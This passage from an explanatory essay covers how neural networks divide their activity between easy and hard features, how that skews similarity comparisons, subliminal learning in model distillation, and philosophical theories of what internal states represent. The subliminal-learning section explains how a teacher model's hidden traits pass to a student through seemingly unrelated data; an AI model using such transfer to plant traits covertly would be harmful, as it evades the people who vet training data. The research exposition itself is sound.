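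The network still uses its encoding of the hard answer, even though that encoding has a small share. The researchers took the average difference between the activations for "odd" and "even" and added it to the hidden layer or subtracted it. This reversed the hard answer on every input without changing the easy one, and the same method worked for the easy answer. The hard answer needed a smaller push because its two states were closer together.

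Networks learn the easy answer first, which might explain why it takes up a larger share of their activity than the hard one. To test this, the researchers trained some networks on the hard answer until they had mastered it before adding the easy one. The gap narrowed, but the easy answer still had the larger share. Two networks can therefore give the same answers on the training and test data but divide their activity differently because they learnt in a different order.

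Lampinen and colleagues think the rest of the gap exists because there are more ways to compute a hard answer. As with the two ways of computing exclusive-or, these methods use different intermediate states, and the regression counts only activity that varies with the final answer. They therefore repeated the analysis with a separate label for each of the 16 possible patterns of the four entries, so that activity representing the hard task's intermediate steps would also count. This didn't close the gap when the network learnt both answers together. But when it learnt the hard answer first, the gap disappeared, and in some cases the hard task scored slightly higher. The gap therefore seems to depend on both the order of learning and the number of ways to compute each answer.

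Properties present in 10% of the training examples also got a smaller share than equally difficult ones present in 50%, though the networks computed all of them perfectly. In transformers, answers earlier in the output tended to get a larger share.

The property that is easiest to learn doesn't always take up the largest share of a network's activity. Colour took up the largest share in one type of image network, but shape did in ResNets, even though they too learnt colour fastest. Some combinations of training methods also slightly favoured the harder answer. It would therefore be risky to guess from a network's behaviour how it divides its activity.

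### What this does to comparisons of geometry

Methods that compare distances give most weight to whatever varies most. Suppose the easy answer e and the hard answer h are each either 1 or −1. Network J has hidden units 3e and h, and Network K has e and 3h. Both undo the scaling in the next layer, so both output e and h. Network L has one hidden unit, 3e, and outputs only e. The easy answer explains 90% of the variation in J's hidden layer but only 10% in K's.

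| Inputs that differ in | Distance in J | Distance in K | Distance in L |
|---|---|---|---|
| e only | 6 | 2 | 6 |
| h only | 2 | 6 | 0 |
| Both | 6.32 | 6.32 | 6 |

J and K compute the same function, but the distances in the two networks have a correlation of −0.38. The correlation between J and L is above 0.99, though L can't compute the hard answer.

Lampinen and colleagues found the same pattern in trained networks. Networks that computed both an easy and a hard answer looked very similar to networks that computed only the easy one. Networks trained on the same hard task didn't look particularly similar even to each other. Methods that simplify a hidden layer by keeping the directions of greatest variation can also lose the information needed for the hard answer. With only two such directions kept, one network still gave the easy answer perfectly but was at chance on the hard one, which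 needed at least four.

As with C and D, a measure that allows any linear map would give J and K a perfect score. But networks that solve a hard problem in different ways can discard different information, and then no map can fully convert one network's activations into the other's.

If easy and common properties dominate the activity of every large model, models could score as highly similar because they share those properties, yet still differ in how they represent harder ones. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the dominance of simple properties might also help explain why very different models match brain recordings about equally well, though nobody has shown that this is the reason.

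### Learning by imitation

A network's history may also include distillation, in which it learns from a teacher's outputs on a limited set of inputs. A student of E trained only on fruit with equal yellowness and length could turn out like F. Even a student that closely matches its teacher's outputs can still differ internally, as we saw with the disorderly copy of the skull network and with the bird classifiers that lost information about crests.

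In 2025, Cloud and colleagues found that imitation can also pass on traits that the training data don't seem to contain, which they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes one example, in which Cloud's team told a teacher model that it loved cats and had it continue sequences of numbers. They removed every response that contained anything other than numbers and trained a student model on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student then sometimes named the cat. Cloud and colleagues found the effect in several OpenAI models and in the open model Qwen2.5, but not when the teacher and student had started from different weights.

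A toy network shows how this is possible. It has two adjustable weights, p and q, which both start at zero. Its answer to a question about numbers is p + q, and its liking for cats is p. Training the teacher to like cats raises p to 1, which also changes its answer about numbers to 1. One student starts identical to the original network. Another has a different fixed weight in a later layer, so its answer about numbers is q − p. Both students learn only to match the teacher's answer about numbers.

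| Network | p and q after training | Answer about numbers | Liking for cats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 1, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Student with the same starting weights | 0.5, 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Student with a different later weight | −0.5, 0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |

The first student comes to like cats without any training on cats, and the second comes to dislike them. Cloud and colleagues proved more generally that, under certain conditions, if a student and teacher start with the same weights, imitating the teacher moves the student's weights in a direction aligned with the teacher's change.

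Later studies confirm the effect but disagree about when it occurs. Nief and colleagues found it in Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3, but not in Llama 3.1. They trained students with LoRA, a method that leaves the original weights alone and learns a small addition to them. The effect was strongest when this addition was neither too simple nor too complex, and it vanished when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the prompt. One student named the wolf 50.4% of the time if the test included the standard instructions that had accompanied its training, but 12.9% of the time without them. (The rate before training was 8.9%.)

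Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, did find the effect when they trained all the weights, so it isn't simply a product of LoRA. Their model was much smaller, and unlike Nief's it hadn't been trained as a chatbot. They also found that teacher and student don't need the same starting weights. The table gives their results for the Pythia family of language models. A run counts as a success if the student gave the teacher's animal a higher probability than any comparison student did.

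| What teacher and student shared | Successful runs | Median rise in probability in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Everything (same model) | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Starting weights, but not the order of the data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Order of the data, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

A shared history isn't necessary for the effect, but it makes it much stronger. This counts against the explanation in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) that the teacher behaves essentially like a random network and that a student needs the same starting weights to decode its output. Starting weights may also matter less in other models. In the OLMo family, students that shared only the training text with their teacher succeeded more often (48%) than students that shared only the starting weights (37%).

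Part of the signal can be how often the teacher uses particular numbers. The teacher's preference had changed these frequencies, even though the data had nothing to do with animals. When Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's sequences with random numbers that had the same frequencies as the first numbers in its responses, 40–92% of the effect remained in Pythia and 5–36% in OLMo.

It is unclear whether students acquire a concept in this way. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) points out that most experiments can't show whether the student has picked up the teacher's preference for owls or only the concept of an owl. The original model could already talk about owls, so the concept isn't new to the student. It seems more likely that training makes the student more ready to use a representation it already has. The transfer is also imprecise. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal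 Learning* (2026) found that a student can acquire a related trait more strongly than the teacher's own.

Some students learn new abilities from their teachers. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher learnt to predict the outputs of a small random network, and its student partly acquired this ability from unrelated data. But the student had to train on the teacher's probabilities, not just on the text the teacher produced. In every experiment, students remained less capable than their teachers.

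### Which differences could ever show up?

Some effects of training history show up on new inputs. Sorters E and F disagree when shown an unripe lemon, and moving the coin from its usual place reveals what the CoinRun agent had learnt. Finding the right input is difficult because the tester has to know which properties went together in training.

J and K compute the same function, so no input can distinguish them, but further training can. Suppose we add a new output to each network, with its weights starting at zero, and train it on examples in which e and h are always equal. Each weight's correction is proportional to the activation of its hidden unit, so J's new output becomes 0.9e + 0.1h and K's becomes 0.1e + 0.9h. When e is 1 and h is −1, J gives 0.8 and K gives −0.8. Lampinen and colleagues saw a similar effect when they trained new classifiers on the hidden layers of their networks.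 If the easy and hard answers both predicted the new label well, the classifiers relied mainly on the easy one.

Other differences, such as the order of a network's hidden units, would never show up in either way. Different histories can also produce exactly the same weights. In the first example, a network can become E because its weights started at 1 and −1, or because they started at zero and it trained with the length sensor switched off. Neither testing the network on new fruit nor training it further could reveal which of these had happened. If two such networks differ in their concepts, the difference must lie in their histories or their surroundings.

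## Does training history settle what an internal state is about?

Two networks with the same weights can have different training histories. Some philosophers think this could mean that matching states in the two networks are about different things, while others think history is irrelevant.

### Two orchards

Two orchards each photograph their apples and train a network to sort them. The two sets of photographs are identical, pixel for pixel, a coincidence that would never occur in practice. All the ripe apples in them are red and all the unripe ones are green. One owner measured the sugar in each apple and labelled it 1 if it was ripe and 0 if it wasn't. The other supplies a shop that wants red apples for its window, so she held each apple against a colour chart and labelled it 1 if it was red and 0 if it wasn't. The two sets of labels are therefore the same. The orchards also use the same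 program, starting weights and order of pictures, so every correction during training is the same and the finished networks are identical to the last bit.

In each network, one hidden unit is very active when a photograph shows a red apple and inactive when it shows a green one. Does high activity mean "ripe" in the sugar orchard's network and "red" in the colour orchard's? The answer determines what counts as a mistake when the networks process photographs of apples unlike those in training.

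| New apple | Activity of the unit | If high activity means "ripe" | If high activity means "red" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red and ripe | High | Correct | Correct |
| Red and unripe | High | Mistaken | Correct |
| Green and ripe | Low | Mistaken | Correct |

Like the fruit sorters, these networks have no concepts, because they can't use the unit's activity in any other thought. But concepts also have to be about something, so the same question would arise for a system that had them.

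### The disjunction problem

The simplest theory is that a state represents whatever causes it. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* explains, Fodor objected that this would make error impossible. If both cats and crumpled paper can cause a state, as both faces and sockets did in the earlier example, the state would represent "cat or crumpled paper", so taking the paper for a cat would be no mistake. This is called the disjunction problem because every apparent mistake adds an "or" to the content. The problem also affects thoughts about absent things. If a friend's story about a childhood dog reminds you of your old cat, the theory implies that your thought is about cats or stories about dogs.

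The strongest correlation doesn't help settle what an internal state is about. Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, points out that a brain state usually correlates best with its immediate causes, such as other brain states, rather than with objects in the world. Also, given the state, "an eagle or a crow" is always at least as probable as "an eagle". And a weak correlation can be the one that matters, as when a faint sign of a predator is enough to make an animal run. In both orchards, the unit correlates best with the values of certain pixels, but nobody built the networks to detect pixel values.

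Teleosemantics is an attempt to solve the problem by appealing to functions. On these theories, what a state represents depends on the job that evolution, learning or a designer gave it. A heart that can't pump still has the function of pumping blood, which is why we can say it has failed. Similarly, a state with the function of marking ripe apples could occur by mistake. Such functions usually come from history, and the orchards differ in their history. But the main teleosemantic theories weren't designed for such a case, and they don't all imply the same thing about it.

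### What learning recruited the state to indicate

Fred Dretske holds that one thing indicates another if, in the local conditions, the first never occurs without the second. A ringing doorbell indicates a visitor, but it would stop doing so if squirrels started pressing the button. On his account, a state represents something if learning gave the state control over behaviour because it indicated that thing.

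During training, the unit indicated both redness and ripeness. In the colour orchard, training seems to have recruited it for indicating redness, because a red apple would have received a 1 even if it had been sour. In the sugar orchard, one could say that training recruited it for indicating either property. The label depended on sugar, which supports ripeness, but the unit indicated ripeness only by indicating redness, which supports redness equally well.

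Dretske noticed this difficulty in ocean bacteria that can't tolerate oxygen. Tiny magnets inside them pull them towards magnetic north, and so down into mud with little oxygen. If someone holds a bar magnet above them, they swim up and die. This looks like a natural case of misrepresentation, but only if the function of the magnets is to indicate where there is little oxygen. If their function is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field, they worked correctly.

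His solution in 1986 was to require that the creature be able to learn any number of new ways of detecting the same thing. Suppose a network could also learn to recognise ripe apples by smell, by firmness and by the sound they make when tapped. These signals have little in common except ripeness, so it would be natural to say the network detects ripeness. The networks in the orchards can only use colour, so by this standard the sugar orchard's unit doesn't determinately mean "ripe". Barry Loewer replied that learning stops at death, when the list of ways a creature has learnt is complete, and nothing then prevents the state from representing that list. A network's learning also stops if an engineer fixes its weights after training.

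Dretske's definition of indication is also strict. If the sugar orchard's photographs had included a single red, unripe apple that activated the unit, the unit wouldn't have indicated ripeness. Real training data nearly always contain such exceptions.

### What the users of the state need

Ruth Millikan's theory begins with the consumer of a state, the part of the system that uses it. The state represents the condition that had to hold in the past for the consumer's response to succeed in the way that explains why such consumers survived. A frog, for example, snaps at anything small, dark and moving. Snapping only helped the frog's ancestors when the thing was food, so on Millikan's theory the state behind the snapping means that there is food there, even though the frog can't tell food from a pellet of the right size.

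In both orchards, the consumer is the output layer, which turns the unit's activity into a verdict. In the sugar orchard, a verdict of 1 matched the label only if the apple was ripe, whereas in the colour orchard the apple had to be red. On Millikan's theory, the units therefore seem to have different contents, even though the networks are internally identical.

Paul Pietroski objected to this kind of result with a story about imaginary animals called kimu. A mutation gives some kimu a brain state that occurs when they see red, and they enjoy it so much that they climb a hill every morning to see the sunrise. This keeps them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, so the mutation spreads. On Millikan's theory, the state means that there are fewer snorf in that direction. Pietroski thinks it obviously means "red", because the kimu might know nothing about snorf and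 would walk into a crowd of them to reach a red flag. Millikan accepts this consequence of her theory because she thinks that what a state represents can differ from what triggers it. She argues that if the two had to match, a tortoise could never think that there was food nearby, because nobody can see that something is nutritious.

Karen Neander's theory, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes, supports Pietroski's view of the kimu. She holds that a perceptual state represents what evolution selected the system to respond to. The kimu's eyes respond to red and have never responded to an absence of snorf, so evolution can't have selected them to respond to that absence. She adds that if a system responds to a nearby cause as a means of responding to a more distant one, its state represents the distant one.

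If we treat training as a kind of selection, her theory makes the meaning of the sugar orchard's unit depend on why ripe apples are red. If ripening turns the apples red, the network responds to ripeness by responding to redness, and the unit means "ripe". But if sunshine separately ripens the apples and reddens them, ripeness doesn't cause the unit's activity, and the unit means "red", as it does in the colour orchard. Two theories that both appeal to history can therefore disagree about whether these training histories give the units different meanings.

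### What explains the success

Shea keeps the link with success but doesn't require a consumer, because brain circuits have so many loops and side connections that it's hard to find a part that only uses representations. He begins with a task function, which is an outcome that a system produces robustly and that some process has stabilised. That process can be natural selection, learning from feedback or, in organisms, the outcome's contribution to staying alive. Deliberate design can also provide a task function. When a macaque learns to pick up grapes, moving its arm and getting the grape both help to establish the habit, but only getting the grape does so directly, so getting the grape is the task function. The contents of the macaque's internal states are the facts about the world that most directly explain how it manages to get grapes.

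In the sugar orchard, training seems to have stabilised verdicts that agree with ripeness. The unit's correlation with ripeness explains this agreement directly, while its correlation with redness explains it only because redness was correlated with ripeness. So the unit means "ripe" there and, by the same reasoning, "red" in the colour orchard.

This is the clearest answer so far, but it depends on how we describe what training stabilised. The program compared each output with a number in a file and never had contact with apples. If the outcome that training stabilised was a match with that number, it was the same outcome in both orchards, and the unit's activity would mean something like "the label is 1" in both. This is less of a problem for a macaque, because it eats the grape.

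One could answer that the numbers recorded sugar in one orchard and colour in the other, and that each owner wanted a network that detected that property. Shea counts a designer's intentions as a source of task functions, but he says they can't explain where meaning originally comes from, because they already depend on what the designer has in mind. If the unit got its meaning from the owners' intentions, it would mean "ripe" in roughly the way a mark on a clipboard does. The orchards could avoid relying on anyone's intentions by building robots that pick apples, measure them and correct their own weights. If one robot measured sugar and the other measured colour, their training would have depended on different properties of the apples themselves, whatever their owners had in mind.

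### Twin Earth

The idea that identical internal states can refer to different things predates teleosemantics. In 1975, Hilary Putnam imagined a planet called Twin Earth that is just like ours, except that the liquid in its rivers and taps is a chemical he called XYZ instead of H₂O. It looks and tastes like water and quenches thirst. Before anyone knew chemistry, a person on Earth and their double on Twin Earth could have been in exactly the same internal state (ignoring the water in their bodies) when they said "water". Yet Putnam argued that the person on Earth was referring to H₂O and the double to XYZ. If a traveller had brought back a flask of XYZ, people on Earth would have mistakenly called it water.

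According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Putnam's argument has persuaded many philosophers. The packing-house example in the first section, where one network learnt from lemons and its twin from citrons, has the same structure as his case. If he is right, identical weights don't guarantee identical reference.

The orchard case is harder because each of Putnam's speakers has encountered only one of the two liquids, whereas every apple in front of either camera had both a colour and a degree of ripeness. The orchards differ only in which property the owner checked before labelling each apple. Someone could accept everything Putnam said about water and still doubt that this difference is enough to change what the unit represents.

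### Swampman

Donald Davidson's Swampman thought experiment is the main objection to theories that rely on history. Lightning strikes a swamp and, by chance, the molecules form an exact duplicate of Davidson. Swampman greets Davidson's friends and writes philosophy, and nobody notices a difference. But he has no evolutionary history and has never learnt anything, so on a teleosemantic theory he has no beliefs about his surroundings and his remarks mean nothing, at least at first. Many people find this very hard to accept.

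The equivalent for networks is a random number generator that happens to produce the sugar orchard's weight file. The resulting network would sort apples exactly as well as the trained one. Yet on Dretske's, Millikan's and Neander's theories, its units wouldn't represent anything, because no training or selection produced them.

Millikan replies that Swampman isn't a member of the group that a theory of representation is about. We can learn about one person by studying others because shared ancestry and natural selection make people alike, whereas Swampman resembles us by accident. Before modern chemistry, anyone would have mistaken XYZ for water, but it still isn't water. In the same way, Swampman's states might look like thoughts without being thoughts. In *The Status of Teleosemantics, or How to Stop Worrying about Swampman*, Papineau likewise presents teleosemantics as a scientific reduction,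 like the identification of water with H₂O, and argues that Swampman isn't even the start of an objection to it.

Dretske tried to weaken the intuition by imagining that a storm in a junkyard assembles a replica of his old Toyota Tercel, perfect except that the needle on the "fuel gauge" doesn't move. We would be inclined to call the gauge broken, but nobody designed it to do anything, so it isn't failing to do anything it should.

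Shea isn't satisfied with Millikan's reply. We could predict Swampman's behaviour as well as Davidson's, which suggests that the two share something that supports the predictions. Shea argues that representations explain success and failure, and when Swampman first appears, nothing yet makes some of his actions successes and others failures. Contents would therefore explain nothing, so we lose nothing by denying that he has them. But as soon as he begins to learn from feedback and to do things that keep him alive, he acquires functions and then contents. Because this doesn't require an evolutionary past, the theory is easier to apply to AI systems, as Landau and Keren point out.

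The answer works less well for the random weight file. Swampman starts learning within minutes, but a network with fixed weights never learns, and Shea's condition about staying alive applies only to organisms. The file could sort apples for fifty years without acquiring a function, except from people who decided to use it.

Other philosophers have tried to make the objection harder to dismiss. Peters (2014), in *Teleosemantics, Swampman, and Strong Representationalism*, gives a version that uses only real organisms, so it can't be rejected on the grounds that Swampman is fictitious. *What really lives in the swamp* uses the story to examine scientific explanation. Suppose we send Davidson to one neuroscience laboratory and Swampman to another without telling the scientists which is which. Both laboratories would build representational models, which would predict behaviour equally well and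 be equally useful in medicine. The success of these explanations therefore doesn't seem to depend on history, whether or not Swampman really has representations. If Shea replies that Swampman has already learnt something by the time he reaches the laboratory, we can send him there sooner. In a talk abstract, Rosa Cao similarly notes that historical theories fit poorly with how psychologists and neuroscientists work.

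This argument is convincing about how a system works. Two laboratories that each received one of the orchards' networks would find the same unit, the same response to red pixels and the same effect on the network's decision. But to tell whether the network makes a mistake when it accepts a red, sour apple, they would also need to know what the network was for.

### Theories that leave history out

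If history seems too remote, content could instead depend on something else, such as structural correspondence. On this view, representations work like maps, in which the relations between the symbols match the relations between the things they stand for. Suppose four apples have redness scores of 0.1, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.9 and sugar levels of 8%, 10%, 13% and 15%, and that the unit is more active for each apple than for the one before. The order of the activities matches the orders of redness and sugar level equally well. If we also count apples that weren't in the training data, including red, sour ones, only the match with redness survives. So in both orchards, the content is undecided if we count only the training apples, and it is "red" if we count the others too. Structural correspondence is also too easy to satisfy on its own, since almost anything has a structure that matches something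 else. Shea uses it only in combination with task functions.

A second possibility is that content depends on causal role, meaning a state's connections to inputs, outputs and other states. If only connections inside the network count, then the units have the same content, whatever it is. Philosophers who favour this approach usually have beliefs in mind. For example, part of having the concept of a dog might be a readiness to infer that a dog in front of you could bite. But it is hard to say which inferences matter. If all of them do, the result is the holism that Fodor and Lepore rejected, and nobody has found a smaller set that nearly all users of a concept share and that still distinguishes it from other concepts. The apple networks also have no other thoughts to connect the unit to. We could widen the role to include causes and effects in the orchard, but redness triggers the unit in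 both orchards, so that would favour "red" unless the orchards did different things with the apples.

(Interpretationism, which assigns beliefs on the basis of behaviour, also gives the two networks the same content as long as their surroundings are alike.)

The remaining option is to base a state's meaning on what it does now or is likely to do later. Bence Nanay has proposed defining functions by later effects instead of past ones. On this view, if the sugar orchard sells its apples for eating and will keep the network only if customers find them sweet, then the unit means "ripe", whatever happened in training. Swampman's states would have content from the start, since they would help him survive. The blog post *Teleosemantics & Swampman* also concludes that Swampman's thoughts have meaning, but for a different reason. It argues that we can explain them well by treating them as if something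 had optimised them to match the world, just as we explain a grandmaster's moves by a desire to win.

Shea gives two reasons for preferring actual history. First, almost any behaviour could be useful in some circumstances, so a theory that counts possible benefits gives a state far too many functions. Second, a behaviour's past benefits can help explain why an animal does it today, but benefits that haven't happened yet can't. The first reason is weaker if we count only what people are actually using a network for. The second still applies, because a network's present use doesn't explain how it came to have its weights.

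### A copied weight file

The orchards' networks are identical but have different training histories, whereas copies of one network share a history and can be put to different uses. Suppose a factory that makes Christmas decorations downloads the sugar orchard's weight file and, without further training, uses it to separate red baubles from green ones. The network sorts every bauble correctly. If the unit still means "ripe", then it is wrong about every red bauble, since no bauble is ripe, and the factory's correct sorting depends on thousands of errors.

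That seems absurd. Baker and colleagues offer the more natural view that whether a state carries useful information depends on the task. The texture of a maze's walls is no use to a rat looking for food, but it could become useful if the rat wanted to climb out. Similarly, the unit always carried information about colour, and the factory has found a new use for it.

The table gives the verdict that each theory seems to imply for the orchards and the factory.

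| What fixes the content | Sugar orchard | Colour orchard | Bauble factory |
|---|---|---|---|
| What learning recruited the state to indicate (Dretske) | Undetermined between "ripe" and "red" | "Red" | As in the sugar orchard |
| What its users needed (Millikan) | "Ripe" | "Red" | "Ripe" at first, then perhaps "red" |
| What training selected the network to respond to (Neander) | "Ripe" if ripening causes redness, otherwise "red" | "Red" | As in the sugar orchard |
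| What explains stabilised or designed success (Shea) | "Ripe" | "Red" | "Ripe" from training, "red" from the factory's design |
| Structural correspondence | Undetermined, or "red" | Undetermined, or "red" | "Red" |
| Causal role inside the network | The same in all three | The same in all three | The same in all three |
| Present use | Depends on what the orchard does with the apples | Depends on what the orchard does with the apples | "Red" |

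Millikan's theory could allow the meaning to change because she thinks functions can come from the selection of ideas and practices as well as genes. If the factory tries several files and keeps this one because it sorts baubles well, that is arguably a new round of selection. One successful afternoon seems too little to change the meaning and ten years seems more than enough, but it is hard to say when in between the change would happen.

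Shea's theory gives the copy two conflicting functions, which he accepts can happen. For example, a rat may learn to press a lever that stimulates the reward centres of its brain, and this behaviour then has a function from learning that works against the rat's survival. He expects talk of representation to explain less in such cases. That seems right about the factory. "The unit responds to red, and the factory wants red" explains the success completely, and adding that the unit also means "ripe" doesn't help. Landau and Keren raise the more general question of whether it makes sense to ask what a state represents without specifying a task. Companies routinely adapt one trained model to many uses, so if present use matters at all, two copies of the same file may represent different things at the same time.

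### What would the difference explain?

A sceptic can object that a difference in content between two identical networks explains nothing. Fodor argued that sciences should classify things by their causal powers, meaning what they can bring about. The orchards' networks have the same causal powers, so on this view a science of networks has no reason to distinguish them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that biology doesn't classify things this way. The kidneys of a person on dialysis can't do what healthy kidneys do, but they are still kidneys because of where they came from. This example shows that a science can legitimately classify things by their history, but not that a science of networks needs to.

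Shea can say that the orchards differ in what there is to explain. When the sugar orchard's network accepts a red, sour apple, it makes a mistake, and we can explain the mistake by saying that the unit signalled a ripe apple when the apple wasn't ripe. The colour orchard's network makes no mistake when it accepts the same apple. The behaviour is the same in both cases, so we can tell which one is a failure only if we describe more than the networks.

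Such explanations risk being circular. If the unit's content is "ripe" because ripeness was the condition for success, then saying that the network succeeded because the unit was correct just means that it succeeded because the condition for success held. Artiga reports that Peter Godfrey-Smith and Shea both raised this problem for standard teleosemantics, but argues that the standard theory can answer it. Shea once proposed a further condition, that simple representations must carry correlational information about what they represent. Millikan replied by defending her view that the conditions for success are enough. Shea's condition wouldn't separate the orchards, because the unit carried information about both ripeness and redness in each.

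Even if the explanation isn't circular, there is a plainer one. The sugar orchard's labels recorded ripeness, the network learnt to respond to redness, and this apple was red but not ripe. This covers everything that "the unit misrepresented the apple" does, and also shows why the mistake happened. Describing the network's states by their content would be more useful if the network could judge ripeness by colour, smell and firmness, and switched between them when one was unreliable. Saying that it tracks ripeness would then summarise something that a list of pixels and sensors would miss, and would help us predict what the network would do if its camera failed. But that network would no longer be identical to one that had learnt only to detect red, so the content that history alone supplies is least useful when two networks differ only in their history.

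How the two networks change in further training depends on the labels they receive then, not on their histories. Suppose both orchards resume training and photograph a red, unripe apple, for which both networks output 0.9. The sugar orchard labels it 0, so the error is 0.9 and the correction lowers the output. The colour orchard labels it 1, so the error is only 0.1 and the correction raises the output. The networks now differ for the first time, because the owners are still labelling apples as they did before. If the owners had swapped methods before training resumed, the corrections would have been reversed, even though each network's history would have been the same.

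## Can a system trained on text have concepts of things outside text?

The orchards' networks received photographs of apples. A language model trained only on text receives just what people have written about apples, skin or headaches. It might have concepts of these things, or only of the words for them.

Suppose two systems answer patients' typed questions. Developers trained the first, the text predictor, only to continue transcripts of medical consultations. They trained the second, the triage system, to work out what is wrong with patients, correcting it against diagnoses confirmed by doctors. Whatever a patient types, both systems give the same reply. If someone writes "I have a red patch on my calf", both ask whether it is swollen. Do both have the concept of a rash?

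### From a system's function to its concepts

In 2021, the philosopher Patrick Butlin argued that a system like the triage system could have this concept but a text predictor could not. He starts from teleosemantics, the view that a state's content depends on its job, and adds that this job depends on what the whole system is for. A state has the job of carrying information about skin if that information helps the system do what it is supposed to do. So if we know what a system is for, we can work out what information it needs, and therefore what its states probably represent.

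The triage system is for diagnosing patients and recommending treatment. It would most likely do this by building up a record of the patient's symptoms and history, such as a red patch on the calf and a home in the tropics. The text predictor is for producing likely text, so it needs to keep track of which words have appeared and which usually follow them. Butlin concludes that the states of a text predictor represent the word "rash", while those of a triage system can represent rashes. The same diagnosis can therefore be a success for one system and a failure for the other.

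| Verdict of both systems | Likeliest verdict in a transcript | What the patient has | Text predictor | Triage system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eczema | Eczema | Eczema | Right | Right |
| Eczema | Eczema | Shingles | Right | Wrong |
| Shingles | Eczema | Shingles | Wrong | Right |

A concept must also be reusable. Butlin expects a good triage system to meet this requirement, because it has to represent swelling in an ankle as well as in an abdomen and apply the same medical knowledge to both. The system would also benefit from forming hypotheses. When a patient mentions a rash, it might consider shingles before anyone has used the word, and choose its next question accordingly.

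One objection is that text predictors seem to know facts about the world. GPT-3, the language model Butlin discussed, correctly answered 64.3% of the questions in a trivia test. Butlin replied that a model can name the king of England before John just by representing that sentences like "John succeeded Richard I" are common. He added that we would expect GPT-3 to repeat common misconceptions, which suggests that it represents sentences and not facts.

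Another objection is that people can use a text predictor for diagnosis. Butlin answers by distinguishing two kinds of function. An artefact's proper function is the intended performance that guided its production or modification and so gave it its properties. An expedient function is a use that did not shape the artefact, such as holding a door open with a medical encyclopedia. If a clinic uses the text predictor for diagnosis without changing it, diagnosis is only an expedient function, as sorting baubles was for the sugar orchard's network. Butlin holds that only proper functions determine content, because content is supposed to explain abilities that a process of selection has shaped.

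### What a text predictor might need to know

This argument is weakest where it infers what a text predictor's states represent from the predictor's function. Predicting text well might require keeping track of what the text is about. For example, the Othello network learnt only from transcripts of games, but it used an internal record of the board to predict the next move.

*Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (Williams, 2025) describes a similar possibility for language. Suppose a text predictor has to continue a passage by someone who is bad at geography. It might start from the real capitals of countries and then adjust its answer to produce a likely mistake, using facts about the world to do a purely linguistic task. This also weakens Butlin's point about misconceptions, since a good text predictor should repeat a common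 misconception whether or not it also represents the truth.

But a text predictor could also go directly from words to other words. Its function is compatible with both, so we would have to look inside the network to find out which is true.

### The vector grounding problem

*The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) asks what could connect a language model's internal states to the world. It adapts a problem that Stevan Harnad raised in 1990 about programs that manipulate symbols. If you tried to learn Chinese using only a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, each definition would lead only to more symbols you didn't understand. A language model works with vectors (lists of numbers) instead of symbols, but each vector seems to lead only to more vectors.

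Emily Bender and Alexander Koller make a similar point with a story about an octopus that taps a telegraph cable between two islands. It learns the statistical patterns in the islanders' messages, then cuts the cable and starts replying itself. Its replies may look sensible, but it has no way to connect the signal for "coconut" with coconuts.

Researchers use "grounding" for several things, including links from words to sensory images, to other words or to a database. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that none of these solves the problem, because each connects one representation to another. They argue that a solution requires referential grounding, which connects a representation to the thing it represents. They draw on the theories of content discussed in the last section to set two conditions for it. The representation must carry information about the thing, and learning or selection must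 have given it the function of carrying that information.

They think language models can meet the first condition indirectly. People write about rashes partly because they have seen them, so patterns in text carry information about rashes. Most people's connection with enriched uranium is also indirect, through what others have said or written. Williams points out that people often talk about things that are absent or imaginary, so the word "coconut" is a poor sign that a coconut is nearby. This makes it harder to explain how a model could track particular coconuts, but text could still carry information about what coconuts are generally like.

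The second condition is harder to meet. A model's proximate function is to predict the next token, and its success at this depends only on text. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that a model can also acquire ultimate functions. It would perform these by predicting tokens, but its success would depend on the world outside the text. They identify three possible sources of such functions.

| Source | How it could involve the world | How strong they think the case is |
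|---|---|---|
| Training to predict text | Learning the rules of a game may be the best way to predict its moves | Tentative, and limited to special areas such as games |
| Examples in a prompt | The task may require answers that fit the world, such as the right colour code for "cyan" | Tentative, and the function is temporary |
| Human ratings | Raters reward true answers | The clearest case |

Giving a model examples in a prompt doesn't change its weights. Coelho Mollo and Millière still count this as learning, because there is evidence that it works like a temporary round of training. On Butlin's distinction, it looks more like an expedient use of a finished artefact.

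Surprisingly, their account implies that a chatbot trained only on text might refer to lemons while a model that processes pictures of lemons does not. CLIP, for example, learns to match pictures with captions, and they see nothing in this training that would give its states the function of tracking anything beyond the pictures and captions.

### Ratings, tests and tools

After training a model to predict text, developers of current assistants train it further with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rank the model's answers by criteria such as honesty and harmlessness. A second network learns to predict the rankings, and its predictions serve as rewards for training the language model. Under Butlin's definition, an artefact's proper functions include performances that guided its modification. So if developers modify a model to make its answers true, giving true answers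 becomes one of its proper functions. His argument about GPT-3 therefore doesn't extend to assistants with this further training.

But suppose the clinic trains the text predictor on confirmed diagnoses, and it already gets every case right, so no weights change. Under this definition, diagnosis is still only an expedient function, because it has not shaped the network. If the predictor got one case wrong and training made a tiny correction, diagnosis would begin to become a proper function. Such a small change seems unlikely to give the system the concept of a rash.

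Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, objects that a model trained on ratings is connected to the world only indirectly, through its raters. A frog that snaps at the wrong things goes hungry, whereas a model that gives a false answer loses its reward only if the raters disapprove. The example of the orchards raised the same problem, because the training program had access only to labels.

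Human ratings can give a model functions that involve the world, but only on subjects where the raters know or check the facts. Suppose raters score a model's diagnoses of skin conditions. If they never find out what was wrong with the patient, they may reward whichever diagnosis sounds most professional, and the model's states would then have the function of tracking what sounds professional. If the raters have biopsy results, the model loses reward for a false diagnosis because it is false. Its success then depends on the patient's skin, even though the results reach it through people.

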